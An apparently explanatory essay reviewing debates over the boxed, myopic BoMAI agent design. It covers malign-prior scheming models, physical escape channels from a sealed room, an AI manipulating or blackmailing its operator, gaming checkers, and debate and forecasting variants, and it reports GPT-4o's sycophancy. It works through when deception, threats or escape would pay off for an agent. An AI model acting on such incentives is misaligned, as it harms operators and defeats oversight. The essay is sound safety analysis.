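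The published prior changes this argument considerably and weakens both sides. Dai's starting point no longer holds, because the true model no longer has that particular handicap. Simulating quantum physics takes a computer an enormous amount of time but not an enormous amount of memory, since it can add up the possible histories one by one.

Cohen's reply about speed no longer works either, because the published prior doesn't penalise time. A machine can simulate the aliens' universe between episodes on its long tape, where memory use isn't penalised. The aliens could take the equivalent of a billion years there to prepare a compact simulator of the room, which the machine would copy to its short tape before the door shut. They could also decide between episodes whether to lie in the next one. During the episode, the machine would need only enough memory for a doctored simulator, which may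 be hardly any larger than an accurate one.

The point about short descriptions still holds, because the published prior still favours machines with few internal states. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits more to build a good approximation into a machine than to describe the aliens' universe, and the aliens' machine needs 100 extra cells during an episode. If we ignore the small additional penalty on states, those cells reduce the aliens' machine's 1,000-bit advantage to 900 bits when β is 1/2, and to zero when β is 1/1,024. If the aliens' machine needs no extra cells, a smaller β doesn't reduce its advantage.

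The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't exclude such models either. It covers only models that are accurate about the whole future of BoMAI's behaviour, so it doesn't cover a model whose inhabitants will lie in episode 5,000, however well that model has predicted so far. The theorem does ensure that BoMAI eventually stops using such a model, but only because the model loses probability when its inhabitants lie. Cohen wanted to avoid this kind of trial and error. A long opening period under the mentor wouldn't help much, because the inhabitants would have nothing to gain by lying while a person chose the actions and could predict honestly until that period ended.

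Cohen and colleagues also offer the intuition that an agent wouldn't become unambitious with near certainty by accident, so everything must be pushing it that way from the start. Dai objected that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI before it became unambitious. Cohen agreed, but did not think they could.

### One model or a mixture?

Cohen thought that planning with a single world-model made BoMAI safer than an agent that averages over many. Suppose the true model has a 4 per cent probability and 48 models with scheming inhabitants have 2 per cent each. In an averaging agent, the schemers together hold 96 per cent of the weight and could control its decisions if they all pushed in the same direction. Cohen guessed that they might take over even with a combined share of a tenth or a fiftieth. BoMAI would plan only with the true model, because it is the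 most probable.

But if the true model had only 1 per cent probability, BoMAI would plan with one of the schemers' models, which would then have complete control. Christiano expected something like this. He argued that for most possible laws of physics, the simplest model would contain such beings, and that picking the most probable model is much like drawing one at random. Cohen had not realised that Christiano thought one such model might be the most probable on its own. They left it as a difference of intuition.

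The move from time to memory doesn't affect this argument, since the published agent still plans with one model. Choosing a single model prevents the schemers from combining their shares, but it doesn't help if one of them has the largest share.

### Why the lookup table mattered

Cohen relied mainly on the draft's time penalty to guard against scheming inhabitants. Christiano showed with his lookup-table argument that this defence didn't work for any realistic number of episodes, because a program could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions in advance.

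Cohen thought there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that such beings would dominate the draft's prior. He called that very high and conceded the point. His first idea for a fix was to also penalize the time spent writing the machine's description, but he later settled on counting states.

The argument fails in its original form, because the published prior penalises a large table wherever the machine stores it. But the prior still doesn't penalise computing things in advance if the result is compact, which would let the aliens prepare their simulator between episodes.

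### Could the inhabitants succeed?

Cohen later challenged an earlier step in the argument by asking how the inhabitants could know where to write. He considered a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and one input tape. It has 80 output instructions, each of which can be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That makes 3<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>38</sup>, possible combinations, and nothing inside the simulated universe reveals which one is real. The inhabitants can only guess, however clever they are, and Cohen doubted that sensible beings would spend resources on a guess so unlikely to be right.

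Christiano replied that they could write the same message in many places, including in the positions of star-sized clumps of matter, in unusually violent particle collisions and in a quadrillion cameras. They could also ignore the great majority of output rules, which produce only garbage. The true hypothesis has a similar problem, because one camera on one planet is also an obscure place for a program to read data from.

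This dispute applies to BoMAI whether its prior penalises time or memory. Christiano seems right that a guess that can't beat the odds may still do as well as the true hypothesis, which has to beat similar odds. But this doesn't show that the guess would do better.

The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) that nobody can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a computer program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least not exactly. This may be a problem for the original argument, but it gives little reassurance about practical versions of BoMAI, which would have to be computable. David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the details of this particular prior aren't essential. If he is right, changing the measure of simplicity is unlikely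 to remove the problem by itself.

Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but took it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He was persuaded by the point that an ideal predictor of this kind doesn't assume it is running on a computer. Specifying that fact takes extra bits, which gives an advantage to hypotheses about beings who seek out predictors.

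He also wrote that such a universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care very much about influencing other universes, and they might have to coordinate with rivals trying to do the same. Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

In the comments, one reader proposed a predictor that considers only programs of limited length and running time, and whose total prediction error can't exceed a fixed bound. Another replied that scheming inhabitants of those programs could stay well within the bound and choose when to make their mistakes. For example, a hypothesis that starts 20 bits ahead of the true one can give odds of a million to one against what actually happens and still be roughly level with it afterwards. Limiting the number of errors therefore does little to ensure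 safety if the inhabitants need only one.

The disagreement is still open. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. Nobody has shown that a model with scheming inhabitants would ever rank first on BoMAI's list, and the objection depends on many speculative steps. But no theorem about BoMAI rules out such a model ranking first in the early episodes.

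### What a severe penalty costs

A smaller β makes it more likely that BoMAI will eventually be safe, but also lengthens the period before the theorem applies. The true model needs a lot of memory, so BoMAI will start with cruder models and move to the true one only when the evidence outweighs the penalty for memory use.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a model. Suppose the true model needs d more cells than a cruder rival and gains g bits of evidence over it per episode. If the prior treats them equally in other respects, the true model overtakes after

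d × log<sub>2</sub>(1/β) ÷ g

episodes. With 100 extra cells and 0.1 bits per episode, this comes to 1,000 episodes when β is 1/2 and 10,000 when β is 1/1,024. The table also shows a difference of a million cells, and the value of β that the lemma's proof would require in an earlier example.

| β | Cost of each cell | Episodes if the truth needs 100 more cells | Episodes if it needs a million more |
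|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 152 | 1.5 million |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10<sup>−304</sup> | 1,010 bits | 1 million | 10 billion |

At one episode an hour, day and night, 10,000 episodes take about 14 months and 10 billion take more than a million years. People would therefore only ever use BoMAI with a cruder model.

Cohen didn't think this was a problem. He asked Dai to imagine that BoMAI could consider only world-models below some limit on computation. The best model within the limit would then stand in for the true one, and BoMAI would become benign with respect to it much sooner. As the limit rose, BoMAI would move from one good approximation to the next, and it would become useful once the limit exceeded what a human brain can do. Cohen called the argument "shady", but added that if β was safe and he was wrong, BoMAI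 would be useless rather than dangerous.

The same argument applies to memory, but it needs a new assumption at every stage: that the best model within the limit is harmless. That model could be a compact approximation written by scheming inhabitants. If their model needed 100 fewer memory cells than the true model and fell behind it by 0.1 bits per episode, they would have about 1,000 episodes in which to choose when to act if β is 1/2, and about 10,000 if β is 1/1,024.

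## Can harm still leave the room?

BoMAI could affect the outside world even with no reason to do so. Its influence could leak through the walls during an episode, or the operator could carry it out afterwards. A leak would undermine the argument that BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world. The operator's exit would not, because BoMAI has already received the episode's rewards by then, but people outside could still be harmed even though BoMAI never aimed to harm them.

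### What the walls are made of

Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for the room that they call elaborate but "well within the budget of a nation or a large company". From the inside out, it has five layers:

1. A glass chamber contains the operator, some clothes and nothing else.
2. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass.
3. A concrete box surrounds the vacuum. The computer sits in its inner wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware.
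4. A second near-vacuum surrounds the concrete.
5. A second concrete box has a Faraday cage around it, which is a conducting shell that blocks radio waves.

The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. In an earlier sketch in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams arranged a little like a keyboard, with two beams to block for each key. Blocking one particular beam, the equivalent of pressing the exit button, ends the episode, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the airtight doors. If the pressure in either vacuum rises at any other time, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues say the operator would still have a much safer job than a coal miner or an astronaut.

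Their argument that this room keeps information in rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through vibrations in matter, moving pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes.
- The operator can't control the release of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

Vibration is the hardest channel to close. Unless the room is in orbit, the glass chamber has to stand on something, so at least one solid support crosses the vacuums, and the operator could tap on it. Cohen and colleagues reason that a person has limited energy to spend in an episode, so very fast vibrations would take more than the operator has. Very slow ones can't carry much information in the time available. The inner part of the support would weaken vibrations at the frequencies in between, for example by detecting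 each wave and producing an opposite one further along. The outer part would add enough random vibration to drown out whatever was left.

The aim is to let no more than X bits out per episode. Cohen and colleagues don't choose a value for X, and they leave the detailed engineering of the support to others. A standard formula from information theory shows why they speak of a limit and not of zero:

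bits per second = bandwidth × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal a million times weaker than the noise, about 0.0014 bits get through per second, or about five bits an hour. Making the noise a thousand times stronger cuts this to about 0.005 bits an hour. Adding noise always lowers the rate, but no finite amount brings it to zero.

### How much a small leak matters

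A leak gives BoMAI a reason to act on the outside world only if the effects can come back and change its rewards before the episode ends.

Suppose an operator has agreed on a code with an accomplice outside, and BoMAI could use the pair to raise its reward. If the attempt takes time away from the task, it is worth making only when it is likely enough to succeed. If it takes nothing away from the task, any chance of success is enough. Sealing the room better therefore weakens the incentive, in most cases until it is too weak to matter, but only a perfect seal would remove it.

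The safety theorem requires that no loop of this kind exist at all. If one did, the true world-model would not be benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then be false, because it would require the true model to use more memory than itself.

The space penalty might still offer some protection. As long as nobody uses the loop, a world-model in which the room is sealed predicts everything as well as the true model and needs less memory, so it should rank higher. BoMAI could then keep acting as if the room were sealed, even though it isn't. A slight leak therefore might not ruin the design, but no theorem covers this case.

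The three assumptions also describe a room with only a person in it. Cohen suggested in the forum thread that a machine could replace the operator for tasks with a measurable result. It might read BoMAI's text as the recipe for a protein, make the protein, measure what it does and set the reward accordingly. He added that this example "invites renewed focus on the impermeability of the box". A protein laboratory would give BoMAI far more to use than a person and some clothes, and Cohen and colleagues do not try to show that the same walls would hold.

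### Channels nobody has discovered

Joe Collman, who commented on the 2019 draft, suggested that the paper present the sealed room as a requirement rather than an assumption. Whoever builds the room has to find and rule out every way for information to escape, knowing that BoMAI may already have won over the operator.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could do this. The commenter thought the design was thorough as engineering but couldn't deal with channels that physicists don't yet know about. Cohen had argued that such channels were harmless, since nobody outside would have a detector for an unknown signal. The commenter answered that a signal could move matter directly or feed into some other channel without anyone detecting it. Cohen agreed that he had been hasty, but still thought it unlikely that other channels exist, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could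 use one.

The same critic objected to the whole approach, arguing that building a box that a superintelligent AI can't escape means trying to outsmart it, and that a system that isn't safe with arbitrarily large amounts of power "is not safe, full stop". BoMAI fails that standard because it would take control of its reward if it had unlimited power over the world during an episode.

Cohen argued that relying on an impossibility is different from outsmarting someone. If he can prove that something is physically impossible, he doesn't mind depending on an AI's failure to find a way to do it. Someone in the thread pointed out that people can only prove what is impossible under a particular theory of physics, and a superintelligence may well have a better theory. Cohen accepted this but thought a proof that rests on a very probable physical assumption was still worth having.

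He seems right that the critic's standard is too strict. People depend on physical limits all the time, and a person in a glass chamber has few means of affecting anything outside it. But the critic is right that the design works only if its list of physical channels is complete. In their second paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that no designer can close every loophole in the way an advanced agent gets its reward, so they close off the world beyond the walls all at once. A room whose walls were only software would be much less secure, since people have repeatedly found ways out of programs that engineers built to confine untrusted code.

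One commenter thought the walls hardly mattered because an agent takes the easiest route to full reward, which for BoMAI would be manipulating the operator. BoMAI would not try to break out as long as manipulation remained easier. The commenter concluded that making the operator harder to manipulate would make escape relatively more attractive.

Cohen replied that if this were the real source of safety, the design would not be safe. He wrote that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". An agent that expects 9.99 out of a possible 10 from a charmed operator can still gain up to 0.01 by interfering outside, so charming the operator reduces the incentive to interfere but doesn't remove it. On Cohen's view, BoMAI needs a secure box even with its short horizon, because a leak could increase the agent's reward within a single episode.

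### What the operator takes home

Even if the room is perfectly sealed, the operator eventually leaves with BoMAI's advice, some of which may be harmful in ordinary ways. One commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms everywhere, which might kill so many birds that pests multiply. The episode would be over before anyone noticed, so nobody could lower the reward for that advice.

The same commenter worried that BoMAI might hide a code in a long answer that would cause copies of it to spread, because it would find the prospect of ruling the universe rewarding. Cohen answered that nothing connects this prospect to the way BoMAI chooses actions.

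Dai won $40 for describing a more troubling side effect, which starts from BoMAI's incentive to influence the operator's state of mind. Dai worried less about hypnosis than about BoMAI talking the operator into a view of the world in which it deserves full marks, or giving a series of answers that feel so insightful that the operator rewards them generously and wants more. Dai put the probability that the best strategy would be something like this, or hypnosis, above 90 per cent if episodes and answers were long enough. The operator might then leave the room and want to tell everyone about BoMAI's ideas.

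BoMAI would gain nothing from an idea spreading, but an idea that people find irresistible might spread anyway. Dai feared that a bad one could permanently limit what humanity achieves. He thought a good long-term future may depend on people eventually getting difficult moral and philosophical questions right, and that an extremely persuasive mistake could prevent this without killing anyone.

Cohen thought it plausible that operators would become "devoted" to BoMAI in some sense, but he did not think this would lead to catastrophe, because most people with an unusual mission are unable to take over the world or wipe out humanity, and BoMAI has no incentive to teach its operator how. He argued more generally that surprising things tend not to happen unless something is optimising for them. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence trying to spread a ruinous idea would probably succeed. They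 disagreed about how likely it was to spread one by accident while trying only to win over one person in a closed room. Cohen offered Christianity as a benchmark, which he thought neither contagious enough nor harmful enough to count as the catastrophe Dai had in mind.

Cohen also compared BoMAI to the first nuclear reaction. That reaction would produce temperatures the atmosphere had never reached, so people were right to ask whether the air would catch fire. A generally intelligent agent would produce states of mind no human has been in, and people would be right to ask whether these could cause a disaster. Dai answered that his worry was more specific than a fear of the unprecedented. The comparison also leaves out that physicists could answer the earlier question by calculating how fast burning air would lose heat. Nobody has equations for what an extremely persuasive argument does to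 a person or to that person's friends.

Cohen's principle is less reassuring when the side effect is correlated with the effect being optimised for. He acknowledged one such correlation, since running BoMAI makes sense only if satisfying the operator tends to produce technological progress, which is also a side effect in the outside world. Pleasing ideas may also tend to be contagious, because people like to pass on things that struck them as profound. BoMAI may therefore often find contagious ideas when it searches for pleasing ones.

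On the other hand, BoMAI tailors its message to one person, the operator, and may have a long record of how that person responds. The operator's friends are different people, and they will hear the idea from someone with ordinary powers of persuasion. If each believer persuades 0.5 other people on average, the expected total is two believers, including the operator. At 0.9, it is ten. The idea keeps spreading only if the average is at least one. BoMAI's reward doesn't push the average up to that level or keep it below, and running many copies of BoMAI would give many different ideas a chance to reach it.

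Chatbots have since provided some evidence about the first half of Dai's story. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, so many users protested that the company soon restored it for paying customers.

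These events support Cohen's guess about devotion and show that devotion can have unplanned effects outside the conversation. They are much weaker evidence for the second half, in which an idea passes from person to person and does lasting damage. ChatGPT also spoke directly to hundreds of millions of people, while BoMAI would speak to one operator at a time. But BoMAI would presumably be far more persuasive, and no experience with chatbots can show what that would be like.

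### Tinkering with the operator's room

Cohen's practical answer was that people could learn from the mistake if an operator was manipulated. If someone left the room hypnotised, the designers could divide the room in two. One operator would talk to BoMAI, and the other would watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with no power except to end the episode. If that failed, they could try something else. In another exchange, Cohen proposed a monitor who could set all the episode's rewards to zero if they saw anything suspicious.

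Dai replied that repeated attempts raise the odds of a disaster. Suppose there are many ways to manipulate an operator, and a few of them are catastrophic. The designers run the risk of catastrophe only once if they abandon BoMAI after the first manipulated operator, but if they block that method and start again, BoMAI finds another and they run the risk again. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming each round carries the same independent risk.

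| Risk per round | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Cohen said that Dai's conclusion didn't seem right to him, and repeated that nothing pushes the manipulation towards catastrophe. He was in effect expecting the case in the table's bottom row. The two left the question unresolved and hoped that others would give their views.

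The rounds may not be equally risky, though, because each fix blocks manipulation that observers can recognise, so more of what remains is manipulation they can't. A second operator might notice a colleague's glazed expression, but would have more trouble recognising manipulation if the colleague had simply become convinced of something. A monitor who punishes suspicious behaviour also gives BoMAI a reason to choose methods that don't look suspicious. Tinkering works well for failures that people can see and survive, but Dai's example might be hard to see because the people affected would think they had learned something important.

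Dai suggested a more modest precaution, limiting the number of exchanges in an episode and the length of each answer. This gives BoMAI less room to build a persuasive case, but also to explain a good answer.

### Threats

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than ordinary deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards. Even after getting them, it would have no incentive to undo any harm it had already started, because it doesn't care what happens outside. They give two reasons for thinking blackmail isn't extremely dangerous.

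The first is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who might serve it knowingly or unknowingly. The operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, so BoMAI could hardly make a threat credible. This works well against a threat that needs the operator's cooperation, such as "you will release a virus", but less well against one that relies on the operator acting unknowingly. A person who has been told that some unspecified part of their future behaviour will cause a disaster doesn't know what to avoid, and can't stop acting altogether for the rest of their life. Colleagues could isolate the operator for a while, but the published design doesn't provide for this.

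The second reason is that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat available. BoMAI benefits only from the operator's belief in the threat, so it would choose whatever the operator found easiest to believe. A threat against the operator's family or reputation would probably work better than a threat to end the world. A bluff would earn as much reward as a real threat if the operator believed it. This is a good reason to expect blackmail to do limited damage outside the room, though the operator could still be blackmailed.

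The operator can also defend against a threat by leaving. Suppose BoMAI makes a threat in the first of ten steps and earns nothing for that step. If the operator gives in and awards full reward from then on, BoMAI gets 9.0. If the operator leaves, BoMAI gets zero. Honest work at 0.8 per step would earn 8.0, so the threat has the higher expected reward only if the operator is at least 89 per cent likely to give in. On a task so hard that honest work earns only 0.2 per step, that threshold falls to about 22 per cent. BoMAI therefore has the most incentive to blackmail the operator on difficult problems, which are presumably the ones people would most want its help with.

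An operator who understands BoMAI also has little reason to give in to a threat. Once BoMAI has collected its last reward, it is indifferent between keeping a promise and breaking it, so giving in doesn't make the operator safer. A sensible rule would be for operators to leave at the first threat, and to tell everyone that they always do. BoMAI would learn from experience that threats end episodes early. The rule would work only if operators recognised threats and followed it even when frightened.

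### Suffering inside the simulations

A commenter called cousin_it asked how BoMAI would know to avoid running simulations that contain a great deal of suffering, a harm that could occur entirely inside the room. Cohen replied, "It does not," and said somebody would have to add this feature to the design. He awarded cousin_it a $20 prize for the question.

BoMAI might cause suffering inside its own simulations, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person can feel pain, the true model would contain everyone who is suffering now, and other models would contain people who never existed. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation could feel anything, but BoMAI would simulate so many people that even a small probability that they feel pain might matter a great deal.

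Planning makes the problem worse because BoMAI's exhaustive search covers every possible conversation with the operator. Many would be gibberish, but others would include the cruellest things anyone could say to this particular person. Even if BoMAI never sent those messages to the real operator, it would have to calculate the simulated operator's reaction to each of them.

The safety theorem doesn't rule out suffering inside a world-model, because a model can be benign and still contain any amount of it. The space penalty does little to discourage such models, because a machine can simulate whole populations between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised.

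Excluding every world-model detailed enough to contain a mind, the obvious remedy, would also exclude the true model, because the real world contains minds. That would make the Prior Support Assumption false, and the learning and safety theorems both depend on it. A practical version of BoMAI might avoid the problem by predicting what people type without simulating how they think, much as a person can guess a friend's reply without recreating the friend's brain. Nobody has shown how accurate such predictions can become before the program making them begins to resemble the person.

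## Would such an agent be useful enough to build?

BoMAI would be most useful for problems whose answers the operator can check before leaving the room. Its reward depends on what the operator thinks of an answer by then, so a wrong answer that convinces the operator gets the same reward as a correct one.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell when it is correct. Christiano made the same point about the draft. The human-level theorem has the same limit, because it concerns only reward.

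Testing the answer outside and entering the reward afterwards would make the reward depend on outside events that BoMAI's text could influence, which would give BoMAI a reason to influence them. The rule that makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world therefore also prevents anyone from rewarding it for correct answers about that world.

Another problem is that BoMAI would falsely answer "no" to Dai's medical question to keep the operator in the room. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai suggested replacing the reward at every timestep with a single reward for the whole episode. The operator could enter it at any time, or enter several and have only the last one count. Cohen agreed that one reward could end the episode.

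With a single reward between 0 and 1, the truth and a false reassurance can each earn 1.0. Dai said this change would only partially solve the problem. Telling the truth would no longer reduce BoMAI's reward, but it wouldn't increase it either. BoMAI would give whichever answer the operator finds more persuasive, and a worried operator may prefer to hear that nothing is wrong. The published design still uses a reward at every timestep.

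### Problems harder than manipulating the operator

One commenter on the draft argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because once it could predict the operator accurately, it would manipulate them whenever honest work was likely to earn less than full reward.

"Harder" here has to mean "lower expected reward" rather than "more effort", because BoMAI searches through every policy and effort doesn't reduce its reward. Suppose an operator asks for a cancer treatment. BoMAI's best honest proposal is complicated and would earn 0.6 on average. It could also offer an elegant but false proposal, which would earn 0.9 if the operator missed the flaw and nothing otherwise. BoMAI will choose the false proposal if the operator has less than a one-in-three chance of spotting the flaw. If the operator would spot it half the time, the false proposal is worth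 only 0.45 on average, and BoMAI will choose the honest one.

Cohen accepted the commenter's conclusion, but he expected manipulating the operator to be quite hard compared with other tasks. He said that if it turned out to be easy, the designers could change the setup until it was hard.

Making the operator harder to manipulate could also make escape more attractive, as the commenter warned. Cohen replied that BoMAI's safety depends on a secure box, not on an easily manipulated operator. He also doubted that promising the agent a high reward for jumping through a few hoops "will save us".

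The stricter the operator, the more the BoMAI design depends on a box that doesn't leak. If nothing can leak out, a stricter operator gives BoMAI no new reason to interfere outside, and honest work becomes its best option once manipulation no longer brings more reward. If something can leak out, BoMAI could gain the difference between the maximum reward and what the operator would give by interfering outside. With a maximum of 10, that difference is 0.1 for an operator who would give 9.9, but 4 for one who would give 6.

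### Answers a machine can check

For some tasks, a machine can set the reward, as in Cohen's protein example, so the agent doesn't need to convince anyone. A program can also run software through a set of tests, or check a formal proof line by line and give no reward if it is invalid, however persuasive it is.

BoMAI would still be working only for the test result. It would exploit a bug in the proof checker if that earned more reward, and a protein that scored well on the measured property might be poisonous. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) describes a similar risk for an automated laboratory assistant, whose overly eager search might produce a drug with disastrous effects. The post's precautions include favouring drugs similar to ones already tested and running thorough trials on animals and people. With BoMAI, such trials would take place after the episode, so they could protect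 patients but wouldn't change what BoMAI was trying to achieve.

Many of the questions people most want to ask, like whether a plan for building a safe AI would work, have no such test. Cohen and his coauthors suggest three ways to get better answers to these questions.

### Sending in a better judge

The simplest approach is to keep improving the operator. In the forum thread, Cohen imagined sending an eminent cancer researcher to ask BoMAI for a research proposal. The researcher would test the proposal outside and might find it worthless, but would return knowing more about what doesn't work. Cohen thought a correct idea would probably appear eventually, because BoMAI would have to convince an increasingly well-trained judge.

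The 2021 paper adds a second kind of episode. After finding that a convincing solution was faulty, a team of operators asks BoMAI for a new one. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that the new solution will fail. If that argument persuades them, they are better prepared to judge the next proposal.

Dai objected that the criticism is no more trustworthy than the proposal, since BoMAI chooses both to sound good. The team would need another episode to hear the case against the criticism, then another for the case against that. If each argument has ten plausible counterarguments, following every chain to a depth of five takes more than 100,000 episodes, or over eleven years at one episode an hour, day and night.

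Cohen conceded that the search grows exponentially. But he expected an operator who moderated such exchanges to get noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good, so that BoMAI would learn that reasoning correctly was a good way to seem convincing. Dai thought the operator might instead have many weaknesses, which the exchanges would expose one after another. He saw no way to find out which would happen without testing a superintelligent AI.

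Cohen's plan seems strongest for the cancer researcher, because experiments outside the room can show that an answer was wrong, however well BoMAI argued for it. It is weaker for a question such as how to build a safe AI with no box. Cohen said he would ask BoMAI that, and then ask why the answer would fail. But testing the answer in practice might cause the disaster people hoped to avoid, so they would have only BoMAI's arguments to judge it by.

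### Two debaters in one room

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI does the criticising. A person asks a yes-or-no question, and two agents argue about it in text. One is rewarded if the person decides "yes", and the other if the answer is "no". The hope is that a false argument will convince fewer people when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws.

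Debate doesn't remove the incentive to seek power. Dai asked whether debate was safe in the sense that BoMAI was meant to be, and Cohen answered "No!" Either debater could gain by persuading the judge to create another AI that would take over the world, replace the judge and declare that debater the winner.

Dai suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a box, where opening the door ends the episode. In Cohen and colleagues' version, both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate is over. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a debater with a 5 per cent chance of winning expects 0.05 if it stays and argues, and 0 if it sends the judge out to build an ally. Even a debater that is certain to lose gains nothing by getting the door open.

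Dai also pointed out that if each debater had to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation would have to contain the other, which is impossible. Cohen proposed having each debater's world-model predict the result of a pair of actions, one from each side. The debater would then choose its action assuming that its opponent would make the most damaging reply. Dai thought this should work, but he still found it hard to predict what would happen when superintelligent AIs competed to persuade a human judge.

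He worried mainly about manipulation. A losing debater could claim that its opponent was trying to take control of the judge's mind, and that the judge must not read another word that opponent wrote. The judge couldn't safely ask the opponent to respond, since the accusation might be true.

Cohen suggested that the judge should always obey such a warning, but then give the accuser only a 25 per cent chance of winning. A debater who otherwise had a 40 per cent chance would have no reason to make a false accusation, although one with a 10 per cent chance still would. Dai pointed out that this rewards real manipulation, because a debater who tried it would have a 75 per cent chance of winning even if the opponent caught it and warned the judge. Both debaters might therefore race to manipulate the judge first.

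Cohen then proposed that the accuser should have to expose the manipulation by argument, and that the judge should punish the manipulator if the argument succeeded. This works only if seeing through an attempt to mystify the judge is easier than mystifying the judge. Dai compared the danger to a buffer overflow, a programming flaw that can let an attacker take over a computer by sending it specially made data. If human minds have a similar flaw, the opponent's arguments would come too late to protect the judge.

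Dai couldn't find an argument for this assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add. Experiments with ordinary debaters can show how well judges recognize ordinary bad arguments, but can't rule out a weakness that only a far more capable debater would find.

### Rewarding better forecasts

Cohen's original idea was to reward an answer for how much it helps a person predict things. Cohen and colleagues return to this idea in their 2021 paper because truth is hard to define precisely in ordinary language, but a forecast's accuracy is easy to score. They call a statement enlightening if it helps people make better predictions.

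This variant of BoMAI receives no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability that it will happen. If that probability is c, BoMAI's score is

log(c) if the event happens, and log(1 − c) if it does not.

BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the expected score. Suppose the event is a drug shrinking tumours in a trial, and BoMAI gives it a probability of 80 per cent. The table uses natural logarithms to show how BoMAI would value different forecasts by the operator.

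| Operator's forecast | Score if the drug works | Score if it fails | BoMAI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.64 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

The expected score is highest when the operator's forecast matches BoMAI's own. BoMAI therefore has a reason to explain what it knows to an undecided operator. Making the operator nearly certain would be worse for BoMAI than saying nothing, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

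The score depends on events in the outside world, which could give BoMAI a reason to make the forecasts come true. To prevent this, BoMAI gets a log of how earlier events turned out and predicts how the log will continue, assuming its own actions don't affect it. It therefore predicts no benefit from rigging the results. It still needs the box, because without it BoMAI could gain by taking power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

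A drawback of this arrangement is that BoMAI ignores the real effects of its advice. If the operator runs the drug trial and improves it after the conversation, the drug's chances may change, but BoMAI's forecast won't account for this.

The operator can also make good forecasts without understanding the subject. If BoMAI can guess which event the operator will have to judge, it can tell the operator to enter, say, 80 per cent. Cohen described a related problem with his early version, in which the operator would face a random question about whether some chemical would have a particular effect. With a naive scoring rule, BoMAI would advise the operator to answer no, because most chemicals wouldn't have the effect. He hoped that a better rule would lead BoMAI to provide useful information.

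He also saw that BoMAI might answer a question about curing cancer by teaching economics, if the operator had more to learn there. Choosing forecasting tasks related to the question would make this less likely. Cohen said he didn't have much confidence in the approach, and the published theorems don't cover this variant or the boxed debate. But the variant improves on the original BoMAI in one respect, because a false belief that makes the operator's forecasts worse now lowers BoMAI's reward.

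### Keeping up with agents outside

A boxed adviser may give good answers and still be too slow to compete. Christiano asked under what conditions anyone would want to use BoMAI. He expected to be left behind if he relied on it while other people had "more liberal AI advisors helping them do crazy stuff". Cohen measured competitiveness by usefulness per unit of computation. He thought BoMAI had high potential by this measure because it is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner, apart from its unusual prior.

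Cohen acknowledged a different drawback in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He said that people could build a boxed, myopic agent, but that it "couldn't really interface in a high frequency way with the economy". The interviewer replied that any business would by default want an agent without this constraint.

Companies now deploy agents that work very differently from BoMAI. *Position* (2025) notes that AI agents can write and run code and use external tools. If such an agent's program fails on a live system, the agent can read the error message and try again immediately. BoMAI would have to wait for the operator to leave, try the program and come back for another episode. Even if each episode took only an hour, one room could produce at most 24 rounds of advice a day.

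This would rule BoMAI out for trading shares or defending a computer network, but would hardly matter for planning a two-year clinical trial. A computer inside the room could also test some programs without outside contact. BoMAI therefore seems best suited to slow research and to problems that a machine can check, where one good answer could be worth a great deal.

### The pressure to open the door

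The owner of a very capable boxed agent might still want more from it. One commenter on the draft expected owners to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. The drives that Omohundro predicted in AI systems would then reappear in their owners, who would seek power because their rivals were seeking it. The commenter's example was competition between China and the United States.

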